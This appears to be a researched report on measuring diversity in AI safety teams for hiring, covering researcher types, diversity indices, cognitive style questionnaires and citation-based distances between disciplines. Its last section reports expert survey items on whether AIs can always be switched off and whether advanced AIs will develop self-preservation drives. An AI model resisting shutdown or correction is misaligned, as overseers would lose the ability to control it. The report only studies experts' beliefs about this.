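Safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted iterators, as did organizations with fewer than ten staff. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff prioritized amplifiers. Few wanted another connector. Small organizations had the least use for one because most had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to carry them out. One of the report's authors argued in a comment that five iterators, an amplifier and a connector would achieve more together than 30 iterators on the same topic. This is an experienced observer's opinion, which the interviews did not test.

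The three types are partly functions and partly ways of thinking. Management is a kind of work that appears on a résumé. Connectors and iterators, however, can have the same job title and differ mainly in how they decide what to do. MATS's staff warn that the types are loose and that experienced researchers often fit more than one.

Consider a hypothetical team of eight, coded once by function and once by MATS type.

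| Members | Career | Function | MATS type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Research engineers with long records of experiments | Engineering | Iterator |
| 2 | Research engineers who have mostly led projects | Engineering | Amplifier |
| 2 | Research engineers known for proposing new lines of research | Engineering | Connector |
| 1 | Former government policy analyst who coordinates projects | Policy | Amplifier |

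The eight-person team looks nearly uniform when coded by function and as varied as possible when coded by MATS type. By function, seven members fall into one category and one into another, for a Blau index of 0.22. By MATS type, the team divides three, three and two, for an index of 0.66, the maximum for eight people in three categories.

Coding by function requires further choices. "Research engineer" could count as research or as engineering. If four of the seven have spent most of their time on research and three on engineering, separating the two raises the functional score for the same careers from 0.22 to 0.59.

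The coding can also decide who gets the job. Suppose the team is choosing a ninth member from two finalists.

| Team | Blau index by function | Blau index by MATS type |
|---|---|---|
| Current eight | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| With an operations specialist who would be an amplifier | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| With a research engineer who would be a connector | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Each finalist raises one score and lowers the other, so a manager who picks the categories after meeting the finalists can justify hiring either one. It is safer to write the categories down before advertising the post.

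The useful categories may also change. MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Technical organizations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. Demand for amplifiers was growing too. A team that sought variety in 2024 by hiring people who run experiments in different ways might now need variety among the people who decide which experiments to run.

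### What a résumé establishes

A résumé is good evidence of the kinds of work a person has been exposed to. The manager can confirm with a former employer that the accident investigator spent six years investigating accidents, and can reasonably infer some familiarity with crash evidence, witness interviews and writing safety recommendations. For iterators, a résumé can also be evidence of how a person works. yams and colleagues suggest that, of two postdoctoral researchers with equal time in academia and work of similar quality, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions is the better iterator.

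Connectors are much harder to recognize. The 2024 interviewees agreed most widely on having several experts talk with the person at length, usually over weeks. Amplifiers' careers vary too much for there to be a typical résumé, although management experience is a strong sign. By late 2025, according to MATS, organizations were learning far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who had, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Some found that a three-month project was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

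Those employers were mostly trying to judge ability, and a difference in thinking may be easier or harder to detect than that. But a list of past jobs contains much less information than three months of working together. It can't show what the accident investigator learned in those six years, or whether the lessons will still affect what they notice after a year among research engineers. Two investigators with identical résumés could disagree about whether aviation's methods suit AI at all.

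## Cognitive style questionnaires

On paper, the engineer who plans every experiment weeks ahead looks just like the nine researchers who would rather try something and see what happens. The manager could find this difference by asking applicants how they prefer to work. Psychologists have written many questionnaires that ask this, and five come up repeatedly in research and training on teams.

### What the questionnaires ask

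Michael Kirton, a British psychologist, published the Kirton Adaption-Innovation Inventory (KAI) in 1976. People rate themselves on 32 items, and their total score places them on a scale from highly adaptive to highly innovative. Oklahoma State University Extension, which uses the KAI in team training, describes adaptive people as trying to do things better and innovative people as trying to do things differently. The inventory is supposed to measure how people solve problems, not how well they solve them.

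Christopher Allinson and John Hayes designed the Cognitive Style Index for managers in 1996. Its single scale runs from intuitive (judging the whole situation by feel) to analytical (working through the details in order).

The Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI) gives three separate scores, so a person can score high on all three. The knowing scale measures a liking for facts and logic, with statements such as "I want to have a full understanding of all problems". The planning scale includes "I like detailed action plans", and the creating scale includes "I like to contribute to innovative solutions".

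The object-spatial-verbal questionnaire measures how people use mental pictures and words when they think. Aggarwal's doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Style Diversity in Teams*, gives the example of thinking about a building. Someone with a strong object style sees a bright, clear picture of it, while someone with a strong spatial style is more likely to imagine the blueprint. Someone with a strong verbal style relies mainly on words.

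People taking the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator choose one answer from each pair. They are then classified as extraverts or introverts, sensing or intuitive types, thinking or feeling types, and judging or perceiving types, which makes 16 combinations.

| Questionnaire | Format | Result | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAI | 32 items rated 1–5 | One score, 32 (adaptive) to 160 (innovative) | 0.88 |
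| Cognitive Style Index | 38 statements marked true, uncertain or false | One score, 0 (intuitive) to 76 (analytical) | 0.84–0.92 |
| CoSI | 18 statements rated 1–5 | Knowing, planning and creating scores | 0.72, 0.85, 0.73 |
| Object-spatial-verbal | 45 statements rated 1–5 | Object, spatial and verbal scores | 0.81, 0.85, 0.76 |
| Myers-Briggs | 93 choices in a common version | One of 16 types | About 0.8 per pair |

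### Consistency and stability

Internal consistency is a kind of reliability that measures how well a person's answers to similar questions agree. The figures in the table are respectable, but they leave a good deal of error in one person's score. The KAI figure comes from *The KAI Cognitive Style Inventory* (von Wittich and Antonakis, 2011), a study of 213 Swiss management students whose scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With a reliability of 0.88, the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. Two applicants' scores would have to be about 15 points apart before the manager could be 95% confident that the applicants really differed.

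Larger differences are easier to detect. The planning scores in Pandolfo's student data imply an error of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the nine researchers score between 2.0 and 2.6, an applicant who scores 4.5 almost certainly reports a stronger liking for plans than they do.

A manager who hires for the long term also needs scores to be stable. According to KAI Centre's *Adaptors & Innovators*, a person's behavior is flexible but their preferred style does not vary. Kirton's own retest data show good but not perfect stability. Scores taken seven months apart correlated at 0.82, so about a third of people would move by more than 9 points. Allinson and Hayes reported a correlation of about 0.90 over four weeks, although people may remember some of their answers for that long. Evidence on the stability of the object, spatial and verbal styles is less direct. Aggarwal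 cites research in which gifted children aged 11 to 13 already specialized in one of these styles without training in a particular field.

The Myers-Briggs types are less stable than the scores behind them. The psychologist David Pittenger reported in 1993 that as many as half of people get a different type when they retake the test after five weeks. Many people score near the middle of a scale, so a small change in score can move them from a "thinking" type to a "feeling" type. A manager who calculated Blau's index for a team from the 16 types would count some of these chance differences as diversity.

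### One style or several

A KAI score is usually a single number, but researchers disagree about how many things it combines. They investigate this with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Kirton found three groups, covering originality, efficiency and conformity to rules and groups. Beene and Zelhart (1988), in *Factor Analysis of the Kirton Adaption-Innovation Inventory*, found the same three among 249 American students and 40 university administrators. In 2005 Im and Hu found four, because the originality questions split into generating ideas and preferring change. *Exploration of the Factor Structure of the Kirton Adaption–Innovation Inventory* also supports these four groups.

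The dispute matters for hiring because people can reach the same total in different ways. One engineer might have many unusual ideas and follow every lab procedure, while another has few ideas and ignores the procedures. Both could score 100, so the KAI total would show no difference between them. For this reason, *Creativity in Life Sciences R & D* (Taylor, 1987), a thesis on scientists at four large research organizations, used the KAI's subscales to sort the scientists into types. Its setting is much closer to an AI safety team than the settings of most KAI research.

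The Cognitive Style Index has a similar problem. Gerard Hodgkinson and Eugene Sadler-Smith argued in 2003 that intuition and analysis are two separate scales instead of opposite ends of one. If they are right, a researcher who is good at both gets a middling score, and so does one who does little of either.

### Style and personality

Most personality psychologists describe people by the Big Five traits: extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. If a style questionnaire mostly measures these traits, an employer learns little from it that an ordinary personality test would not show.

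Von Wittich and Antonakis gave their students the KAI and, ten days later, a 240-item personality test. More innovative students tended to be more extraverted (a correlation of 0.39) and more open (0.40), and less neurotic (−0.23), agreeable (−0.29) and conscientious (−0.32). None of these correlations is large, but the traits account for mostly different parts of the KAI score. The five traits, gender and a few other background variables together explained 50% of the variation in KAI scores, and 67% after correcting for measurement error. KAI scores were unrelated to intelligence (0.01), which supports Kirton's claim that style differs from ability.

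Von Wittich and Antonakis looked at 15 studies in prominent journals that used the KAI to predict an outcome, and found that none had controlled for the Big Five. In their own test, 53 of the students led small groups through an investment decision. Once personality was taken into account, the leaders' KAI scores did not help predict how the other group members rated their leadership. But a short exercise with students is weak evidence about a research team, and leadership is only one thing cognitive style might affect.

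Xu and Tuttle (2012) seem to disagree. They wrote a free nine-item alternative to the KAI, tested it on practicing accountants, and reported that it is not highly correlated with the Big Five. But the individual Swiss correlations were not high either. The better test is how well all five traits together predict the score.

The Myers-Briggs overlaps more obviously with the Big Five personality traits. In 1989 Robert McCrae and Paul Costa found correlations of about 0.7 between its extraversion scale and Big Five extraversion, and between its intuition scale and openness. The thinking–feeling and judging–perceiving scales correlated at 0.4 to 0.5 with agreeableness and conscientiousness, respectively. The Cognitive Style Index probably overlaps too, since the liking for order and detail it measures is close to conscientiousness. The object-spatial-verbal questionnaire looks least like a personality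 test, because its questions are about imagery and words.

Managers who hire for cognitive style may therefore also select for other traits. An applicant hired for scoring as highly innovative will, on average, be somewhat less agreeable and less conscientious than one who scores as adaptive.

### Do the measures agree?

Researchers using different questionnaires often say they are all studying cognitive diversity. Pandolfo tested whether three such measures give similar scores to the same teams in a sample of 552 engineering students on 148 project teams. The measures were the four-item scale of perceived diversity, the spread of members' CoSI scores, and the spread of their conscientiousness, which an earlier dissertation had proposed as a proxy for cognitive diversity. Depending on the measure, 113 to 137 teams had enough answers.

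| Pair of measures | Correlation between team scores |
|---|---|
| CoSI spread and conscientiousness spread | 0.20 |
| Perceived diversity and CoSI spread | 0.12 |
| Perceived diversity and conscientiousness spread | −0.09 |

The highest correlation, 0.20, is far below Pandolfo's minimum of 0.50. Even the three CoSI scales were not closely correlated. Teams that varied a lot in planning style were only slightly more likely to vary in knowing style (0.16).

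This was an undergraduate thesis, and it appears to have no published replication. Pandolfo also chose the three measures because they were conceptually distinct, so low agreement is not surprising. Two rival style questionnaires might agree much better, and the CoSI's developers found that it agreed with other style measures, including the KAI.

Some of the disagreement must be noise. The reliability of the teams' average perceived-diversity ratings was only 0.21. This limits their expected correlation with any other measure to about 0.46 (the square root of 0.21), so they had almost no chance of reaching 0.50. But correcting for this would raise the correlation of 0.12 to only about 0.26. The thesis is reasonable evidence that the three measures are not substitutes, at least among first-year students who had known each other for two months. A manager who reads that "cognitive diversity"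 improves teams should check which measure the researchers used before buying one.

### Style diversity in working teams

Ishani Aggarwal, Anita Woolley and their colleagues have studied how style diversity affects teams. They give members the object-spatial-verbal questionnaire, calculate the standard deviation of the team's scores on each of the three styles, and add the three standard deviations. In the terms used earlier, this sum measures separation.

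Aggarwal studied 463 MBA students in 112 teams, each of which spent a semester writing a case about a senior manager. Aggarwal judged the teams' creativity by the number, variety and originality of the charts and diagrams in their reports, with two people rating originality. Teams with more style diversity did slightly better on all three measures. A team one standard deviation higher in style diversity scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher on each, equivalent to 0.4 more diagrams per report, where the average was 3.3. Style diversity explained 4–5% of the variation between teams beyond what gender and ethnic diversity explained. It was almost uncorrelated with gender diversity (−0.03) and weakly correlated with ethnic diversity (0.16).

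The benefit was small because style diversity had opposing effects in these teams. Members of style-diverse teams had a clearer idea of who was good at what, perhaps because large differences are easier to notice, but they agreed less about the team's priorities. In the published version, *Team Creativity, Cognition, and Cognitive Style Diversity*, Aggarwal and Woolley likewise conclude that style diversity both helps and hinders how a team organizes what it knows.

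Disagreement about priorities can lead to errors when the work requires precision. In a laboratory study of 64 teams doing a building task, Aggarwal found that teams with more varied object styles made more errors (a standardized coefficient of 0.35). About half of that association disappeared after controlling for how much members agreed on priorities. Variation in spatial style made no difference. An AI safety team is more like the MBA teams when it chooses its next research topic, and more like the building teams when it carries out an expensive experiment that it can run only once.

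Teams may do best with moderate diversity of cognitive style. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* covers 337 members of the public in 98 randomly assigned teams of two to five. For up to four hours, the teams brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. The researchers combined the results into a score for "collective intelligence", a team's general ability to work together. That score had almost no straight-line relationship with style diversity (−0.06), but when the researchers allowed for a curve, teams with moderate diversity did better than those with very little or a great deal.

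The curve was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but raised the variation explained only from 37% to 40%. Team size accounted for most of the other explained variation. The teams then played ten rounds of a game in which members earned more if they made the same choices without talking. Teams with higher collective intelligence improved faster, so very high style diversity seemed to slow learning indirectly. The direct correlation between style diversity and learning was close to zero (−0.05).

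Judging by the coefficients, the best level of diversity was close to the average for these teams, which the researchers had put together at random from the general public. A team of research engineers is probably less varied. Aggarwal cites studies in which scientists scored higher than artists on spatial style and lower on object style. Adding someone with a different style might therefore bring an AI safety team closer to the best level, but the teams in this study worked together for only an afternoon, and nobody has shown that the curve has the same shape in a research group that stays together for years.

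A team may also benefit from people who combine styles. Aggarwal, Schilpzand and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Cognitive Style Versatility for Collaborative Work*, studied 452 people in 132 teams and found that teams performed better when they included members who were strong in more than one style. These teams had less conflict over tasks and procedures, and the result held after the researchers accounted for ability and several kinds of diversity. Similarly, management teams share more information when their members have worked in several functions. This evidence suggests that a planner who is also comfortable improvising would be a better addition to a team than one who can only plan.

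The thinking styles on a team may matter, as well as how much they vary. An article on Social Science Space describes a study of 83 real innovation teams. In the study, sequential, analytical thinking was associated with less innovation, because members felt less safe speaking up, while holistic thinking was associated with more innovation. These associations were independent of how varied the team's knowledge was, which is a reason to measure style separately from work history.

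### Six teams and a strategy exercise

Alison Reynolds and David Lewis, who teach executives at two business schools, made a much bolder claim in the title of their 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Teams Solve Problems Faster When They're More Cognitively Diverse*. The article is also available from Thinkers50.

Reynolds and Lewis had run a timed strategy exercise more than 100 times with groups averaging 16 people, including executives, scientists and teenagers. But they measured cognitive diversity in only six teams, using the AEM Cube, a tool by the psychiatrist and business consultant Peter Robertson. It measures whether people facing a new situation prefer to use existing knowledge or generate new knowledge, and whether they prefer to apply their own expertise or coordinate other people's. Members' scores varied more on both scales in the three teams that finished in good time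 than in the three that were slow or never finished.

If diversity had no effect on speed, the three fastest of six teams would still be the three most diverse on a given scale one time in 20. The result is interesting, but six teams are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in ability or experience. Reynolds and Lewis called the findings "indicative" and said they were continuing with a larger sample. Lewis also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that develops tools for improving team performance.

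Reynolds and Lewis also observed that 32 managers at one organization appeared much more varied when they rated themselves on the AEM Cube than when the people who reported to them did the rating. They blame pressure to conform, which they say stops managers from showing how they really think. The managers may also have been less varied than they believed. Either way, an employer who hires someone for a self-rated thinking style might not see that style at work.

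### Training a team and choosing a member

In practice, these questionnaires are used mostly in training. Oklahoma State University Extension presents the KAI as a way for teams to solve problems and collaborate better. In *Working with Adaption-Innovation in Leadership Practice*, Sheffield describes three cases of using it to develop leaders. The KAI Centre likewise advises that people whose preferred style doesn't suit a situation need to recognize this and learn to act differently for a while.

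Inaccurate scores are a more serious problem in hiring than in training. In a training session, a researcher who disagrees with being scored as adaptive on the KAI can say so, and the discussion may be useful even if the score is wrong. An applicant rejected because of an inaccurate score has no chance to dispute it. Applicants also have a reason to give the answers they think the employer wants, and the law may restrict which tests an employer can use.

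The Myers-Briggs Foundation says in its ethical guidelines that it is unethical, and in many cases illegal, to make applicants take the test in order to screen them out. Reynolds and Lewis, by contrast, tell employers to "recruit for cognitive diversity", but their six teams were not hired with the AEM Cube, so they provide no evidence of how well it works for such hiring.

The manager could still give the CoSI to the nine current researchers, who have no need to slant their answers to get a job. If their planning scores are spread between 1.5 and 4.5, the team already has planners, and the manager may need to find out why they aren't planning.

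## Disciplinary training and the Rao–Stirling index

The economist who applied for the tenth post would bring a field that none of the nine computer scientists studied, and so would a statistician or a philosopher. Hiring any of the three would raise Blau's index from 0 to 0.18, because the index doesn't measure how different the fields are. But a statistician has probably read much more of what the nine have read than a philosopher has. The Rao–Stirling index takes such differences into account. It is a standard tool in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, for measuring how widely a piece of research draws on different disciplines.

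### Categories, shares and distances

The index combines three properties that Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, identified in definitions of diversity from ecology to energy policy: the number of categories (variety), how evenly things are spread over them (balance), and how different the categories are from one another (disparity). Harrison and Klein use "variety" and "disparity" with different meanings. None of the three properties is enough alone. Twenty beetle species are less diverse than a smaller set of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. An electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that relies equally on three similar sources.

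The formula is Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the team in disciplines i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For each pair of different disciplines, the manager multiplies the two shares by the distance, then adds the results. The following example uses invented distances for a team of three computer scientists, a philosopher and a biologist.

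| Pair | Shares | Distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and philosophy | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.096 |
| Computer science and biology | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.072 |
| Philosophy and biology | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 0.196 |

This total counts each pair once, as Stirling does. Other researchers count both orders (computer science with philosophy, and philosophy with computer science), which doubles the score to 0.392. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (Leydesdorff, Wagner and Bornmann, 2018) uses this second version. Scores from two sources are directly comparable only if both count pairs the same way.

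The figures below use the doubled score because it is easier to interpret. This score is the average distance between the disciplines of two names drawn at random in the same way as for Blau's index. If every distance were 1, the two indices would be equal, at 0.56 for this team.

Including distance also makes the score less sensitive to how finely the manager divides the disciplines. Suppose the manager puts one of the three computer scientists in a separate category for machine learning, at a distance of 0.1 from the rest of computer science. Blau's index rises from 0.56 to 0.72, although the team is the same, while the Rao–Stirling index rises only from 0.39 to 0.41.

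### Choosing between two hires

Suppose a second philosopher and a statistician are the two finalists for a sixth post on this team of five. Statistics is at a distance of 0.2 from computer science, 0.5 from biology and 0.8 from philosophy.

| Team | Disciplines | Blau's index | Rao–Stirling index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current five | 3 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| With a second philosopher | 3 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
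| With a statistician | 4 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The statistician adds a discipline and raises Blau's index more than the second philosopher does, but slightly lowers the Rao–Stirling index. On that index, hiring a statistician is almost like hiring a fourth computer scientist. The second philosopher adds no new discipline but increases the share of one that is far from the majority's.

Stirling points out that people often describe a single option as "diverse" when diversity is a property of the whole system. An economist would add a good deal of disciplinary diversity to a team of nine computer scientists but none to a team of nine economists. If the manager's tenth hire comes from another discipline, the team's score is 0.18 times the distance between that discipline and computer science. The ranking of the applicants therefore depends entirely on these distances, so their source matters.

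### How citations become distances

Researchers usually estimate the distances between fields from citations. They sort journals into subject categories and count how often papers in each category cite papers in every other category. They most often use the roughly 250 categories of Web of Science, a commercial database of journals. The table shows an invented example with three fields. The papers in each field make 100 citations in total.

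| Citing field | To computer science | To philosophy | To biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Philosophy | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Biology | 15 | 5 | 80 |

There are two common ways to turn these counts into a similarity, and both go by the name "cosine".

One distance measure compares the fields' citing habits. To compare computer science with philosophy, a researcher multiplies the two rows entry by entry, adds the products (80 × 10 + 5 × 85 + 15 × 5 = 1,300), and divides the sum by the lengths of both rows. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the result is 1,300 ÷ (81.5 × 85.7), or 0.19. Subtracting this from 1 gives a distance of 0.81. Two fields can be close on this measure without citing each other, as long as they cite the same other fields.

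The other way considers only how much the two fields cite each other. Computer science and philosophy exchange 15 citations. Computer science makes 100 citations and receives 105, and philosophy makes 100 and receives 95. Dividing 15 by the square root of 205 × 195 gives a similarity of 0.075 and a distance of 0.92.

Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, tested how much this choice matters, using all the articles that Web of Science listed for 2010 in 224 categories. They calculated the average Rao–Stirling score of the papers in each category twice, once with each kind of distance. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.18. When they used mutual citation, most distances were between 0.95 and 1, so differences in distance had almost no effect on the index.

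That could change who gets the sixth post. If all the distances in the example were between 0.95 and 1, the team would score at least 0.63 with the statistician and at most 0.61 with the second philosopher, so the manager would prefer the statistician even though neither finalist had changed.

Wang and Schneider also found that the level of calculation matters. Mathematics ranked 221st of 224 for interdisciplinarity when they averaged the scores of individual papers, but 79th when they pooled all the field's references and calculated one score. Both calculations used the same distances. They could not explain the gap, but most mathematics papers may cite a narrow range of work, with the fields cited varying from paper to paper. A research group of five specialists in different fields who never wrote together could show the same pattern.

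Some of the rankings were also hard to believe. Nanoscience, which researchers usually consider highly interdisciplinary, ranked between 175th and 207th on all eight versions of the Rao–Stirling index that Wang and Schneider tried. They recommend no longer using the current measures in policy studies. Digital Science's *Interdisciplinary Research* had also found that the choice of data, method and indicator can produce seriously inconsistent results for the same disciplines and countries. According to the US National Science Board's *Measuring Cross-Disciplinarity Using Publication Output* (2021), such results are unsuitable for comparing countries.

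These tests compared whole fields and countries, which have thousands of papers to average over. A ten-person team has far fewer, so its score is unlikely to be more dependable than theirs.

### A rival formula

Leydesdorff and colleagues object to the formula itself. In an earlier comparison of 20 cities' patents, the Rao–Stirling index had ranked Rotterdam and Jerusalem above Shanghai and Paris, which seemed wrong to them. They blame the way the index combines the number of categories with evenness before it brings in distance. They also cite Ronald Rousseau's proof that the index does not always meet one of Stirling's own requirements, that a more even spread should raise the score.

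For example, suppose computer science and statistics are 0.2 apart, and philosophy is 0.8 from both. A team of twelve with four people from each field scores 0.40. A less even team, with three computer scientists, three statisticians and six philosophers, scores 0.425. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the index is used for. A manager who regards computer science and statistics as nearly the same field might well consider the second team more balanced.

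Leydesdorff and colleagues propose measuring the three properties separately and multiplying them. Their index, DIV, is the share of the available disciplines that are present, times one minus the Gini coefficient (a measure of unevenness), times the average distance between the disciplines present. With DIV, Shanghai came first of the 20 cities and Rotterdam sixteenth.

If there are ten available disciplines, the current team of five has a DIV of 0.15. Hiring the second philosopher would raise it to 0.16, and hiring the statistician would raise it to 0.18, so the statistician is the better hire by this measure even with the original distances. A new discipline counts fully toward DIV however few people represent it, which suits a manager who wants at least one person to consult on each subject. The Rao–Stirling index better suits a manager who wants any two colleagues to have different training.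 Shanghai's higher rank is weak evidence for DIV, because nobody knows the cities' true order.

### Degrees, reading and joint papers

A Rao–Stirling score can describe one person's references, a team's degrees or a team's joint output, and the three scores can differ greatly. Suppose the philosopher in the team of five cites only philosophy, the biologist only biology and the computer scientists only computer science. The team's degrees score 0.39, but each member's reference list scores 0. If the three computer scientists write the team's main paper alone, it will also score 0. Conversely, nine people with computer science degrees might often cite economics, law and neuroscience.

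In *Interdisciplinarity and collaboration*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018) calculated the diversity of each article's references and of its authors' departments, and compared the two across 157,710 articles in *PLoS One*. They sorted 351,822 departmental affiliations into 13 disciplines, mostly by words in the departments' names, and the cited papers into Web of Science categories.

| Property | Correlation between departments and references |
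|---|---|
| Number of categories | 0.13 |
| Evenness | −0.02 |
| Average distance | 0.17 |
| All three combined | 0.09 |

The combined measure is a transformed version of the Rao–Stirling index. When Zhang and colleagues split the articles into top and bottom halves on this measure, an article in the top half for departments had only about a 50% chance of being in the top half for references. The most extreme mismatch was a paper about the relationship between science and policy. Its 52 authors came from 12 of the 13 disciplines, which put it in the top 0.02% for departmental diversity, but almost three-quarters of the articles had more diverse references.

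Among articles in which no discipline dominated, the average number of categories cited rose slightly with the number of disciplines among the authors, from 13.6 for two disciplines to 14.9 for five or more. *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output* (2018) used Italy's official classification of academics by field, which is a better guide to a person's specialty than a department's name. Zhang and colleagues report that, in this study, the diversity of references generally grew with the number of fields among the authors, though some individual papers were clear exceptions.

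The articles in *PLoS One* most often had five authors, so the groups were about the size of a small research team. But people who co-author an article may never work together again. A department is also only a proxy for training. For example, a biologist in a medical school is counted under medicine. Such errors weaken correlations, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than 0.09. Even so, hiring an economist may not lead the manager's team to use economics in its papers.

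### Distances between collaborators

In *DARE to be Different?*, Bone, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) developed the Diversity Approach to Research Evaluation (DARE), which measures the distance between each pair of people instead of first assigning everyone to one discipline. They measure differences in knowledge, which they call cognitive distance, by comparing the subject categories of the journals that each researcher cites. A computer scientist who cites a lot of economics would therefore be closer to the economist than the other eight computer scientists are. Bone and colleagues measure geographic, organizational, institutional and social distance separately, using interviews.

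They tried the method on two medical projects. In the first, 12 people in Britain developed a way to test cancer drugs. The second had 35 people on three continents studying the causes of a neglected disease. Cognitive diversity was 0.13 in the cancer project, where everyone worked in oncology, and 0.56 in the disease project, which combined geology, genetics and epidemiology. Institutional diversity was almost the same in both (0.25 and 0.28), so knowing what kinds of organization the members came from would not have revealed the difference in cognitive diversity.

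DARE also measures whether people work with colleagues from distant fields. The "mean distance bridged" is the average distance between people who interact, with more weight for those who meet often. In the disease project it rose from 0.34 before the start to 0.41 afterward. This was still below the team's diversity of 0.56, so members worked more with people from nearby fields than from distant ones. The manager could do the same calculation a year after hiring the economist to find out whether the nine were consulting the newcomer.

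Bone and colleagues chose the two projects because they expected them to differ, and one of the researchers who developed DARE volunteered the disease project. The results show that the method can distinguish very different teams, but not that it can distinguish similar ones or predict which will do better work. The method is also slow, because interviews with core members last 90 minutes or more. People without publications are difficult to place, which would rule out using it for many applicants for a junior post.

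### Mapping AI safety

Most of these methods need a database that covers a field's publications. Wang and Schneider excluded the arts and humanities, which include philosophy, because journals are not the main outlet in some of those fields. AI safety has the same problem, because researchers post much of their work on arXiv, a site for papers that have not yet gone through a journal, or on forums such as LessWrong. Zhang and colleagues' method counts only references that appear in Web of Science, so it would miss most citations of such work.

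The missing references can distort a score a lot. Suppose an AI safety paper has 40 references: 28 preprints and forum posts by computer scientists, six articles in computing journals and six in philosophy journals. If the distance between computer science and philosophy is 0.8, the full list scores 0.20. If the database contains only the 12 journal articles, half come from each field and the score is 0.40. The score doubles because the database omits most of the computer science references.

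Journal categories also fit the field badly. A paper usually gets the category of the journal that published it, so an argument about moral responsibility in an AI journal counts as computer science. A single category may also cover differences that matter inside a safety team, such as the difference between someone who studies the internal workings of models and someone who studies how models bargain with each other.

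Two recent maps of AI safety research do not use journal categories. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps terms that appear together in the abstracts of AI safety papers. This method could show which topics a team covers, and it works for preprints as well as journal articles. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps who has written papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. It uses co-authorship because writing a paper together is direct evidence of collaboration, while citations are an imperfect sign of intellectual influence.

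Neither map would help much with the economist. The term map includes only terms that appear in at least ten abstracts, so it would probably leave out ideas that are new to the field. The co-authorship map excludes authors with only one paper, because the network would otherwise be too sparse to analyze. That leaves 4,564 people, about 22% of the total, and removes most newcomers, including people who have just arrived from another discipline. Distance on a co-authorship map is also closer to what DARE calls social distance. Two computer scientists with identical training can be far apart on the map because they work in different laboratories.

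For a single vacancy, the manager could do without a database. Bone and colleagues suggest asking people without publications which subject categories best describe their training. The manager could ask the nine researchers and every applicant to divide their training and regular reading among the same short list of disciplines, then calculate the scores using several plausible sets of distances between them. If the economist ranks above the other applicants with every set, the exact distances don't matter. If different applicants rank first with different sets, the manager can't use the index to choose and will have to decide which subject the team most needs someone to know.

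## Measuring differences in beliefs about AI risk

The engineer who thinks the nine researchers are worried about the wrong risk has the same degree and the same kind of career as they do. Scores for functional background and disciplinary training would show no difference, and a cognitive style questionnaire might not either. To find out what this applicant would add, the manager has to measure beliefs. Researchers have measured beliefs about AI risk by asking people for probabilities or how strongly they agree with statements, and by analyzing the arguments people make in public.

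### Agreement scales

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from objections to AI safety that were common in 42 interviews with AI experts. These are the average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
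|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field concluded that the experts held two broad views. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AIs to have a drive to preserve themselves and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

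These clusters are loose. Field identified them from correlations between pairs of answers, and counted correlations as low as 0.25. At that strength, a person in the top half on one statement has only about a 58% chance of being in the top half on the other. The groups in the table also differ much more about whether people can turn AIs off than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. A manager who assigned an applicant to one of the two camps from a single answer would often be wrong about the applicant's other beliefs.

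The sample is weak too, especially for safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, and most came from one fellowship in Cambridge. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. Their two-point gap with industry on whether risks are overstated is unlikely to be due to chance, but so few people, mostly from one program, can't represent the whole field.

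Even with a better sample, some of these statements would be of little use within a safety team. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement about turning AIs off, so at least five of them must have chosen the lowest answer. Their answers set them apart from other experts but hardly differ from each other. The manager's nine researchers are more likely to disagree about whether existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence.

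"Overstated" is also ambiguous, because the answer depends on what a person thinks others are claiming. Two researchers who both put the risk at 5% could answer differently if one mostly hears estimates of 1% and the other mostly hears estimates of 50%.

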